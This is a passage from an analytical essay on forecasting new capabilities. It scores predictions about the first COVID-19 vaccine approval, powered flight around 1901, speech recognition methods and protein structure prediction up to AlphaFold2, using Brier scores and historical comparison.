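| RNA | 48% | 74.0% | 12.8 months | 21 December 2020 |
| Inactivated virus | 39% | 54.7% | 11.6 months | 24 June 2022 |
| Non-replicating viral vector | 53% | 53.8% | 14.6 months | 29 January 2021 |
| Replicating viral vector | 45% | 18.8% | 27.9 months | None by September 2023 |
| DNA | 21% | 7.1% | 30.4 months | None by September 2023 |

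(Live attenuated vaccines never succeeded in the simulation, because all four were at an early stage and short of money.)

Until more than three vaccines had won approval, one type's results did not affect another type's chance of success. After that, each approval lowered every other vaccine's chance of passing regulatory review, but this came too late to affect whether any vaccine succeeded at all. If the six types in the table were completely independent, the chance that all of them fail would be

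0.134 × 0.260 × 0.453 × 0.462 × 0.812 × 0.929 = 0.55%,

which is almost the same as the simulation's own figure.

The first two vaccines that McDonnell and colleagues suggested funding also had nearly independent chances of success in their forecast. They began with the vaccine most likely to succeed, an inactivated one from the Chinese company Sinovac, which succeeded in 35.0% of futures. They then added the vaccine that succeeded most often when Sinovac's failed, the RNA vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. It had a 30.3% chance of success and raised the chance of at least one success by 19.6 percentage points. If the two outcomes had been independent, it would have added 65% of 30.3%, or 19.7 points.

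The model did include a common cause of delay, an event in 30% of futures that made every phase 3 trial take 50% longer. But nothing in it could make all the vaccine types fail together, even though many of the vaccines targeted the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine carries instructions for making this protein (European Medicines Agency [EMA], 2020), and Novavax's protein vaccine contains a version of it (EMA, 2021). Both would have failed if an immune response to the spike had not protected people.

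Suppose there was a 10% chance that no vaccine aimed at the spike could work, and that only inactivated vaccines, which contain the whole virus, could succeed in that case. If each type's overall chance of success stays the same, the risk that every type fails rises from 0.55% to 4.6%, while the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.5% to 95.4%. Someone planning for a vaccine could almost ignore the difference, but a government preparing for none to work would face about eight times the risk. McDonnell and colleagues warned that a large mutation could undermine all the vaccines, but they did not include this risk in their calculations.

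### Scoring the arrival date

Several decisions in December 2020 could count as the arrival. British regulators authorised a vaccine on 2 December and American regulators did so on 11 December, but these were temporary or emergency authorisations, which the definition excludes. Health Canada (2020) authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 9 December, with conditions, under an interim order for COVID-19 drugs. The Jerusalem Post described the Canadian system as very similar to American emergency authorisation, so a strict judge might not count the Canadian decision.

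Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, authorised the same vaccine on 19 December and called this the world's first authorisation under the ordinary procedure (Swissmedic, 2020). Swiss law does not allow emergency approval of vaccines, according to Swissmedic's *Benefits and risks of Covid-19 vaccines* (2020), so this decision clearly qualifies. The EU granted conditional approval two days later. RAPS (2020), a professional society for regulatory specialists, counted only the Swiss and EU decisions as licences through traditional pathways.

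The capability therefore arrived in 2020 whether or not the Canadian decision counts. A stricter definition would have changed the result. EMA's *COVID-19 medicines* shows that the EU did not issue a standard authorisation for this vaccine until October 2022.

We can score the forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

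| Approval by | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 1.7% | 0.97 |
| January 2021 | 14% | 0.74 |
| End of April 2021 | 50% | 0.25 |
| End of 2021 | 85% | 0.02 |
| End of 2022 | 98% | Under 0.001 |

The average is 0.40. Leaving out the last row would raise it to 0.49 without any change in the forecast, so a forecaster should choose the dates before knowing the outcome. A single approval also settled all five rows, so they are not five separate tests.

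The model wrongly made an approval in 2020 unlikely, partly because it treated phase 3 and regulatory review as consecutive stages when they could overlap. In the simulation, review began a month after phase 3 ended and took at least another month. In reality, Pfizer applied to Health Canada on 9 October and to Swissmedic in the middle of that month, and both regulators assessed the data as they arrived.

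The experts also underestimated how well the vaccines would work. They expected an average efficacy of 61%, not far above the 50% that the American regulator required. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had an efficacy of 95% in its trial, where 8 of 18,198 vaccinated people developed symptoms of COVID-19, compared with 162 of 18,325 who received a placebo. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because McDonnell and colleagues defined efficacy as protection against any infection, while the trial counted only cases with symptoms. Still, a very effective vaccine is more likely to pass phase 3, and its trial needs fewer cases to show that it works, so underestimating efficacy could also have led the experts to estimate success rates that were too low and trial times that were too long.

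McDonnell and colleagues also ran an optimistic scenario, with every success rate one standard deviation higher and every duration a third shorter. Even then, the probability of an approval did not pass 50% until January 2021. They reported this scenario separately instead of averaging it with the others. Giving it a quarter of the weight would have raised the probability of an approval in 2020 from 1.7% to at most about 14%.

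### Scoring the winning type

An RNA vaccine came first, which is consistent with the model even though it gave protein vaccines the highest chance of success. The model's figures, 86.6% for protein and 74.0% for RNA, are the chances of at least one approval by September 2023, and the type most likely to succeed by then need not be the most likely to succeed first. There were 92 protein vaccines and 30 RNA vaccines, but many of the protein vaccines were at an early stage. When a protein vaccine succeeded, the first approval took eight months longer on average than for RNA.

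McDonnell and colleagues did not report how often each type came first in their 30,000 futures, but we can estimate it roughly. Dividing each type's chance of success by its average wait indicates how quickly approvals of that type arrive, and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives each type's chance of coming first. That chance is about 30% for RNA, 25% for inactivated vaccines, 22% for protein, 19% for non-replicating vectors and just under 5% for the other two types together.

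With several possible winners, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for all of them, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Our estimate scores 0.63, while giving all six types the same chance would score 0.83. If we ignore the waits and scale only the chances of eventual success, protein becomes the favourite at 29% and the score is 0.72. The model therefore seems to have contained some information about the winner, but readers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from its reported figures.

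The model did better at predicting which types of vaccine would succeed at all. By September 2023 the EU had authorised a vaccine of each of the four types that the model had given a chance above 50%, and no stringent regulator had approved one of the other two types. The average Brier score for these six forecasts is 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation produced 5.5 approvals on average, but the EU alone authorised at least eight vaccines.

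However, the vaccine types did not arrive in the expected order. EMA's *Withdrawn applications and products* dates the authorisation of AstraZeneca's vector vaccine to January 2021. The German regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, noted in *European Commission Grants Conditional Marketing Authorisation for Novavax's COVID-19 Vaccine Nuvaxovid* (2021) that Novavax's vaccine, with an efficacy of about 90%, was the EU's first protein vaccine against COVID-19. It was authorised in December 2021, a year after the first RNA vaccine. EMA (2022) recommended the inactivated vaccine from the French company Valneva six months later, although the model's average wait was shortest for inactivated vaccines. Inactivated vaccines from China might have met the definition earlier if a judge had accepted their trial results as good enough for a stringent regulator.

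### Other forecasts made in 2020

Vladimir Shnaydman and Jack Scannell, who later worked with McDonnell, had published a simpler simulation in April 2020. Applied Clinical Trials' *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020) reports that they found a 40% chance that no vaccine would be approved within 18 months. They gave each of the 80 vaccines then in development about a 10% chance of success and assumed that each outcome was independent of the others. On those assumptions, all 80 would eventually fail only 0.02% of the time, so almost all of the 40% came from the chance that approval would take longer than 18 months. The first approval took eight months. Their forecast scores 0.16 at the 18-month deadline, but they gave no figure for the end of 2020 that could be compared with the 0.97.

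Shnaydman and Scannell recognised that assuming independence would understate the risk. They also found that raising each vaccine's chance from 10% to 11% would lift the chance of an approval within 18 months from 60% to 80%, which is hard to reconcile with this. If the vaccines were independent, raising every chance by a tenth should reduce the risk of no approval from 40% to about 0.4^1.1, or 36.5%, making the chance of an approval about 64%. Something else in the simulation probably changed too.

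Shnaydman published an update on 23 October, within weeks of the Center for Global Development's forecast. *Simulation Model for Productivity, Risk and GDP Impact Forecasting* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2020) gives about a 15% chance of an approval within six months and about 90% within nine. The article treats the end of 2021 as month 18, so these periods end in December 2020 and March 2021. The Brier scores are 0.72 and 0.01. Shnaydman predicted the date better than McDonnell and colleagues did, but was no better at predicting the winner, because Shnaydman thought inactivated vaccines were the most likely to be approved within 18 months. Shnaydman also left out dependence between types, having found no robust evidence about it.

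In late June and early July 2020, a team at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts when a COVID-19 vaccine would be available. According to the McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, the experts' average best guess was that the people at highest risk would have a vaccine in March or April 2021, and the soonest they thought possible was February. American health workers were receiving vaccines by mid-December 2020. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit. The survey did not ask which type of vaccine would succeed first.

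Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, compared these answers with those of 2,064 members of the public. The two groups' typical dates were within three months of each other. Kane and colleagues concluded that both groups had been "overly pessimistic", and that media reports that the public would have a vaccine in early 2021 had been more accurate.

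All of these forecasts leaned towards a later date than the actual one, but they should not count as separate mistakes. The forecasters had much the same evidence, including a long record of vaccines that took years to develop, and two of the teams shared a member.

### What one outcome can show

An event with a 1.7% chance happens about once in 59 tries, so the approval in December 2020 doesn't prove McDonnell and colleagues' model wrong. But it is evidence in favor of Shnaydman's October forecast, which made an approval by the end of 2020 about nine times as likely. Someone who had trusted the two models equally should now give Shnaydman's 90% of the weight, and someone who had trusted McDonnell's nine times as much should now trust them equally. This comparison tests only the models' forecasts of the date, and it doesn't show which of a model's inputs was wrong.

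The outcome is very weak evidence about dependence between types, because success for all four leading types by September 2023 was almost as likely with dependence as without it. The chance was 19% if the types were independent, and 23% if there was a 10% chance that the spike was a useless target and each type had the same overall chance as in the independent case. Failure of every vaccine aimed at the spike would have been much stronger evidence.

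We need many forecasts to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, for example whether events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time. The model covered more than 200 vaccines, but they were all for one virus and many had the same target, so their results amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. A fairer test would use capabilities from unrelated fields.

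## Flight and speech recognition: expected and actual winners

Experts in powered flight and speech recognition published forecasts before anyone knew which method would win. Few gave probabilities, so we can't calculate Brier scores, but we can check what each forecast got right about the date and the winner.

### The contest to fly, around 1901

Airships had made the most progress. In 1884 the French army's *La France* flew a circuit of about eight kilometres and landed where it had started. In October 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize by flying a small petrol-driven airship round the Eiffel Tower and back.

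Nobody had got far with flapping wings. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides on fixed wings before a fatal fall in 1896, though he had planned to add an engine that flapped the wing tips.

Other inventors built large steam-powered machines. The French government paid for Clément Ader's, which failed. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on a 3.6-tonne machine that lifted off its rails in 1894, and then abandoned the work. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown unpiloted steam-powered models for about a kilometre in 1896. He was now building a full-size version, the Aerodrome, with $50,000 from the US War Department.

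The last group built gliders. Lilienthal was followed by Percy Pilcher (who also died in a crash), the Chicago engineer Octave Chanute and, from 1900, Wilbur and Orville Wright. In a 1908 account of their work in *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights divided the field into a school of power and a school of soaring. They preferred soaring, partly because they disliked the waste of mounting costly machinery on wings "which no one knew how to manage."

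The airship and the aeroplane were separate routes to flight, but the two schools of aeroplane builders were pursuing the same route. Both schools needed wings, an engine and a means of balancing, and they differed mainly in which problem they tackled first. A forecaster in 1901 therefore had to predict whether the airship or the aeroplane would win and, if the aeroplane, which school would build it.

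### Newcomb's argument from size

In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American scientists of the time, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's Magazine. His main argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so he concluded that the smallest machine would succeed first. He expected it to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying even one person, he thought, would take "some new metal or some new force."

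The geometry is right, but it leaves out speed. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of speed, so the doubled machine can fly if it goes about 41% faster. At the same aerodynamic efficiency, it then needs about 41% more power per kilogram. The power needed per kilogram therefore grows with the square root of the machine's length, so an engine with four times the power for its weight would support a machine sixteen times as long, if the frame is strong enough.

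Engines had improved by about that much. Chanute, introducing a lecture by Wilbur Wright in the same month, recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 27 kilograms per horsepower, and petrol engines much more. By 1901 steam engines weighed 4.5 kilograms per horsepower and petrol engines about six. Langley's models, which weighed over ten kilograms, had also flown five years before Newcomb wrote about insects.

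Newcomb returned to the subject in an October 1903 article, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). He accepted that a small flat wing could carry a person if it moved fast enough, but asked how the pilot could ever land. His example was a wing of about nine square metres travelling at a few hundred feet a second, which is over 200 kilometres an hour. The Wrights avoided this problem with bigger wings. Their 1903 machine had about 47 square metres of wing and flew at less than 50 kilometres an hour. Flying into the wind that day, it moved over the ground at only about 16 kilometres an hour.

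Newcomb also admitted that his law held only for machines built to the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could use many small lifting surfaces instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed, but doubted that anyone could combine the forces from the separate surfaces. Chanute had already done something similar on a small scale by placing one wing above another and bracing them like a bridge.

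The argument had some force against Langley, who had largely scaled up his successful models to about four times their length. The bigger frame was too weak for the loads on it. A forecaster who knew only the power school's plans had reason to doubt those plans, but not aeroplanes in general.

Newcomb also argued from history that past inventions gave no reason to expect a flying machine. Nineteenth-century inventors had produced the railway and the telegraph, which nobody had been asking for, while problems people had worked on for centuries, such as squaring the circle, remained unsolved or turned out to be impossible. It is sensible to ask how often people solve long-standing problems, but squaring the circle was a poor comparison because mathematicians had proved it impossible with the permitted tools. Flight was known to be possible for heavy bodies, since birds did it, and engines,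 whose weight was one of the main obstacles, were getting lighter.

### Newcomb's preferred winner

Newcomb thought that if people flew using existing knowledge, it would be in airships. Doubling an airship's dimensions multiplies its lifting capacity by eight and its air resistance at a given speed by only four, so bigger airships are more efficient. He suggested one at least 60 metres across and four or five times as long as it was wide.

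This was a better forecast than its reputation suggests. Airships had already carried people round a course and back, which no aeroplane did until 1904. Airships began taking paying passengers across the Atlantic in 1928, about a decade before aeroplanes offered a regular service. An airship was probably also the first to meet the definition of flight used earlier, a trip of at least 50 kilometres to a chosen place against the wind, although its reliability and cost would have been hard to defend.

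The Wrights recalled that newspaper reporters near Dayton, Ohio, also took little interest when the brothers began making flights of several minutes there, because the reporters knew that airships had flown for longer. The reporters were right about what airships and airplanes could do at the time, but they missed that airplanes had more room to improve.

For the aeroplane alone, Newcomb was badly wrong about the date. He believed he had shown that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances by aeroplane. Two months after he published this, the Wrights flew using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Their flights that day were too short to refute him, but in 1905 they flew almost 39 kilometres. In October 1908, *The Limits of Flight* in New Zealand's The Dominion reported that Newcomb still did not share the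 public's belief in great progress. After an aeroplane had travelled from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's verdict against him.

### Why balance came before power

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago on 18 September 1901, Wilbur Wright sorted the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering. He said that engineers had gone some way towards solving the first two. Maxim's machine had shown that an engine could lift its own weight, but nobody could keep such a machine level or steer it. Once somebody solved that, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived."

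A few weeks earlier, Wilbur Wright had been much more pessimistic. His second glider had produced far less lift than the published tables of air pressure implied, and its controls sometimes failed. As he recalled to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. In another version of the story he said a thousand years, so the exact figure is unreliable. Either way, the person closest to success seems to have chosen the right approach but expected it to take far longer than it did.

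The lecture was also too optimistic about the first two difficulties. The tables proved unreliable, so the brothers built their own testing apparatus and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. They also spent months working out a theory of propellers, because no usable one existed. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed.

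Balancing was still the right place to start, because nobody could learn it on the ground. Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years. He balanced by swinging his body, which worked only on small gliders, because a gust pushes harder on a bigger wing while the pilot's weight and reach stay the same. The Wrights instead twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more. The correcting force grew with the size of the wings and the strength of the wind, as the force of a gust did.

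Twisting the wings to control roll had a flaw that the Wright brothers found only by gliding. Sometimes the wing that should have risen slowed down and dropped, because its steeper angle caused more drag. They fixed this with a movable rudder that worked together with the wing twisting. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, which cost little because gravity supplied the power.

Langley worked on power before control. His engine produced about 52 horsepower and the Wrights' about 12, though the two machines weighed roughly the same. A catapult launched his machine from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and both times it fell straight into the river. The pilot, Charles Manly, survived both crashes. Langley blamed the launching gear for the first, and the frame broke up in the second. Neither attempt tested whether Manly could have balanced the machine,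 but he had never flown before, and each attempt risked the whole project.

After the first crash, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take "from one million to ten million years" (quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years*). The editorial was ridiculing Langley, so it would be unfair to treat the figure as a forecast, but the editorial did make the same argument as Newcomb, that materials were too heavy for their strength. The Wrights flew nine days after the second crash.

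Power also mattered. At 27 kilograms per horsepower, the best figure of the mid-1880s, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed about 325 kilograms, nearly as much as the whole 1903 aeroplane with its pilot. At six kilograms per horsepower, it would have weighed about 70 kilograms. The Wrights could leave the engine until last because other people had strong commercial reasons to make engines lighter, while hardly anyone was working on balance.

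The power school had also helped the Wrights, who learned from Langley's book. They took the braced double wing from Chanute, who also gave them much encouragement, and the method of gliding from Lilienthal. The earlier failures were weak evidence about whether a machine with good control could fly, because most of the failed machines lacked it, but they had persuaded the public that flight was out of reach.

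Wilbur forecast dates no better after his success. In October 1906, according to The Centennial Museum of the Wright Brothers, he told Chanute that Europeans were five years away from a flyable aeroplane. On 12 November Santos-Dumont, who had turned from airships to aeroplanes, flew 220 metres. Five years was too long even by a stricter and reasonable standard of "flyable", since Henri Farman flew a full circle near Paris in January 1908.

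### From Pierce's letter to Harpy

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, attacked speech recognition in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America titled *Whither Speech Recognition?* Machines of the time could recognise small sets of words, such as the ten digits, from speakers they had been adjusted for. Pierce thought general-purpose recognition was a long way off. He argued that people make out unclear speech because they know the language and the subject, so a machine would remain very limited until it understood speech almost as well as a native speaker. He also accused researchers of working like inventors who raise money on promises and seldom run an experiment that could prove them wrong.

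The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was optimistic about speech recognition, unlike Pierce, but agreed with him that understanding was the key. From 1971 to 1976 it funded a programme to build "speech understanding" systems. The target was a system that accepted connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and misunderstood fewer than 10% of sentences.

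Carnegie Mellon University built two of the systems. Hearsay-II, the more ambitious one, was meant to combine many kinds of knowledge, as a human listener does. Separate programs handled sounds, syllables, words and phrases, and each posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard", where the others could build on or reject them.

Harpy was much simpler. Before anyone spoke, it combined the vocabulary, the grammar and the possible pronunciations into one huge network, in which every path was a way of saying an allowed sentence. It then searched for the path that best fitted the sound, dropping poor candidates as it went.

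In the final tests, Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and got the meaning of about 5% of sentences wrong, which met the target. Hearsay-II came close to the target on a smaller test. Systems from two other contractors got fewer than half of their sentences right, though their grammars allowed many more words at each point, which made the task harder. ARPA therefore got the date right, and the simplest system won. But the targets were narrow. Harpy worked only because someone could list every sentence pattern in advance, so its success did not resolve Pierce's doubts about ordinary speech.

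Harpy's design borrowed from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program by James Baker. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of unseen states, roughly parts of sounds. Each state has its own probability of producing what the microphone picks up and of leading to the next state. Baker soon moved to IBM, where others were working on the same idea.

### Statistics and then neural networks

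Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM dropped the attempt to imitate a listener. It treated recognition as a problem of probability: given the recorded sound, find the most likely words. By Bayes' rule this means choosing the words W that give the largest value of

P(W) × P(sound given W).

The first factor comes from a language model and the second from a hidden Markov model. The simplest useful language model counts how often each word follows the previous two in a large collection of text. These short word sequences are called n-grams. Suppose a speaker has said "a bowl of" and the next sounds fit "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If the language model gives "I scream" a probability of 0.0001 in that position and "ice cream" 0.2, the products are 0.00005 and 0.08, respectively. The program therefore picks "ice cream" without using the meaning of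 either phrase.

By the mid-1980s IBM's Tangora system could take dictation with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, as long as the speaker paused between words. Hidden Markov models and n-grams then dominated the field for about 25 years. Many experts had underrated the approach because word counts seemed a crude substitute for knowledge of a language. They did not foresee how much more text and faster computers would improve the counts. Pierce was right that a recogniser needs information about what people are likely to say, but that information could be far shallower than a native speaker's knowledge of the language.

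The next winner was also an old idea. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers and tuned on examples until its outputs are right. Researchers had tried neural networks for speech in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they seldom beat a well-tuned hidden Markov model. From about 2010, with more layers, more recordings and much faster chips, they clearly did. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft reduced the word error rate on a test of recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. (The rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.)

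Those early networks were hybrids. They matched sounds to states, but kept the rest of the hidden Markov model and relied on an older system to label the training recordings. Later networks handled the whole task. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, converts sound to text with one network trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. Yet researchers had studied almost all of today's popular subfields extensively by 1998, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Evolution*, a review published in 2023.

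By 2025 the best public models got fewer than 2% of words wrong in clearly read English audiobooks, but about 10% wrong in recordings of meetings, where people interrupt each other and sit far from the microphone.

### What speech researchers expected

Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield has surveyed speech researchers at a specialist workshop every six years since 1997. Respondents read statements about the future and give the year they expect each to come true, or answer "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compiles the five surveys. The table shows the median year for the twelve original statements combined and for six individual statements.

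| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Most new PCs come with dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| People normally book flights by voice over the telephone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
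| A caller can chat to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most systems have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Most systems have abandoned n-grams | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |

Between 1997 and 2009, the combined date moved back by 18 years, so the expected wait grew. The share of "never" answers rose from 17% to 28%. The expected wait then fell from 19 years in 2009 to 10 in 2015 and 9 in 2021, when only 2% of answers were "never". The last column is uncertain because only 21 people answered in 2021, compared with 127 in 2009, and different people attend each workshop.

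The receding dates mostly concern products. In 1997 researchers expected dictation on most new PCs within three years, and in 2021 they dated it to 2020. By 2015, 41% thought booking flights by voice would never become normal. People were by then booking flights on websites, which gave them the same result without speech recognition. Because the statement specified voice, an accurate forecast had to allow for the chance that a rival technology would win.

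Forecasts of accuracy may instead have been too pessimistic. In 2016 Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of phone conversations, the same as it measured for professional transcribers. If that counts as matching an average human, the 1997 forecast of 2020 was only four years too late, while the 2009 forecast of 2035, made with twelve more years of evidence, was 19 years too late. But IBM soon measured a lower human error rate on similar recordings, and phone calls are only one kind of speech. The people who answered "2030" in 2021 presumably used a stricter standard, and the statement doesn't specify one.

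The last two rows are forecasts of the winning method. In 2003, 41% of respondents said that most systems would never abandon hidden Markov models, and 47% said the same of n-grams. Even in 2009, shortly before neural networks' first big gains, the median predicted dates for abandoning them were 2033 and 2045, respectively. By the early 2020s, many of the leading systems used neither. In 2009, Moore and Marxer found no correlation between optimism and years in the field.

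The 1997 results were so negative that the workshop participants agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies saw them. The results came out only in 2005, so anyone who surveyed the published forecasts before then would have missed some of the most pessimistic ones.

### Comparing the two cases

The table shows roughly how accurate each forecast was. For the aeroplane, "date" means the date of a controlled, powered flight with a person on board.

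| Forecast | Date | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1901–1903 | Far too late for the aeroplane | Airship: right for early long flights, wrong in the end |
| Wilbur Wright, summer 1901 | Far too late | Right to solve balance first |
| Pierce, 1969 | About right that general use was far off | Wrong that a machine would need near-native understanding |
| ARPA, 1971 | Right for its narrow targets | Simple Harpy matched or beat the knowledge-rich systems |
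| Speech researchers, 2003 and 2009 | Too late on accuracy if the 2016 result counts | Wrong: most expected the existing methods to last decades longer |

Only Newcomb and the speech researchers got both the date and the method wrong, though whether the speech researchers got the date wrong depends on a disputed standard. Pierce got the date about right and the method wrong, and Wilbur Wright did the reverse.

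In both fields, some experts missed the winner because they judged a method by its results at the time, when it lacked an input that people elsewhere were improving. The glider pilots lacked a light engine, and early neural networks lacked data and computing power. A forecaster who had asked what each method would do with an engine four times lighter, or a computer a thousand times faster, would have ranked them differently. Asking this works best when the input has a measurable trend. Wing control had none, so nobody in 1901 could have predicted its arrival by extrapolating from past progress.

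The winning technologies also drew heavily on their rivals, which makes it harder to say which one won. The first successful neural recognisers still contained hidden Markov models, so in 2012 supporters of either method could have claimed victory. Airships and aeroplanes are easy to tell apart, but Santos-Dumont built both, and better engines helped both even though they competed for passengers.

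Flight and speech recognition are famous partly because their experts were surprised, so we cannot use them to estimate how often forecasters miss the winner. But they show that an expert's record on dates is a poor guide to that expert's judgement of methods. For example, Wilbur Wright's advice in late 1901 on what to build would have been good, even though his estimate of how long it would take was wrong.

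## Protein structure and olympiad mathematics: rival methods on a common test

In 1901 there was no common test for airships, gliders and steam-powered aeroplanes, so Newcomb and Wilbur Wright had to compare them by argument. Protein structure prediction and computer mathematics both had public tests that any method could enter. Forecasters could follow the competing methods' scores for years before one succeeded, yet most still expected success much later than it came.

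### Final shape and folding process

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, or sequence, quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. "Protein folding" can refer to either of two capabilities, predicting the final shape from the sequence or explaining how the chain moves into that shape. A program can predict the shape while providing almost no information about the movements.

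Physical simulation could in principle do both. It calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. One step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. The company D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer, Anton, for this work, while Folding@home divided it among volunteers' home computers. In 2011 Anton's builders reported that it had correctly folded twelve small proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids, whereas many proteins have several hundred.

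Other researchers predicted a protein's shape without simulating its movements as it folds. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, takes fragments three or nine amino acids long from proteins with known shapes, tries many combinations, and keeps those with a low estimated energy.

A third method compares related proteins from different species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. The fourth is deep learning, which trains a neural network on known shapes to predict new ones.

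### The blind contest

Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have sent out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured or will soon measure, but have not published. Teams predict the shapes without being able to look up the answers or adjust their methods to fit them, and assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their correct positions. The score is the average of the four shares, so shares of 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% give a score of 77. Random predictions get about 20, according to Mohammed AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A score of about 70 means that the overall shape is accurate, and a score above 90 means that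 the small details are right too.

For roughly ten years before 2012, the best scores hardly moved. Comparing related sequences then brought substantial gains. The AI company DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won with AlphaFold. AlQuraishi, who develops prediction programs, calculated at the time that the winning score had risen about 1.8 times as much as it had in the average recent contest. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016, nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, when DeepMind won again with a redesigned program, AlphaFold2. Across all the proteins in 2020, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 and gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets.

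The CASP14 organisers considered the problem solved for single protein chains. *DeepMind and CASP14*, an article from the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), quotes the caveat that the targets did not include complexes of several proteins. AlphaFold2 also had not explained how proteins fold. AlQuraishi thought an explanation might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

### What AlQuraishi expected

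After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* suggested that if the trend continued, predicting a protein's overall shape might count as solved in four years, with an average score of about 85. But AlQuraishi saw no real reason to assume the trend would continue without new ideas. He also thought some people had left the contest too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

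Two years later he recalled that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. He had not published that forecast, so we have only his memory of it, but his account is more believable because it makes him look worse. Even when he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80.

His forecast was about right for the rest of the field. In 2018 he expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and he judged that the second-best team in 2020 was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms. A capability arrives when the first developer achieves it, so an accurate forecast for most of the field can still be years too late.

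AlQuraishi was also unsure which method would work. He wrote that he might have called such accuracy impossible without physical simulation, but AlphaFold2 reached it without simulating how a protein folds. He explained the missed date by saying that nobody knows the path before a discovery, so the problem "may take a year, a decade, or a century." That is a good argument for forecasting a wide range of dates, but it doesn't by itself favour a late one.

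### What AlphaFold took from its rivals

The first AlphaFold used related sequences to predict distances between amino acids, then adjusted the protein's shape to fit those distances. In *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, Senior, Evans and colleagues describe three versions, all guided by the predicted distances. According to AlQuraishi, the team began with more complicated methods, including fragment assembly, and found halfway through the contest that adjusting the shape directly was enough. The program also used a physics-based energy formula.

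AlphaFold2 borrowed from earlier work in other ways. It processed the related sequences directly instead of reducing them to statistics, and it could start from the known shapes of similar proteins, which is one of the oldest methods in the field. Its developers trained the whole process as one network, which AlQuraishi and another group had tried earlier with less success. The training examples came from decades of laboratory measurements.

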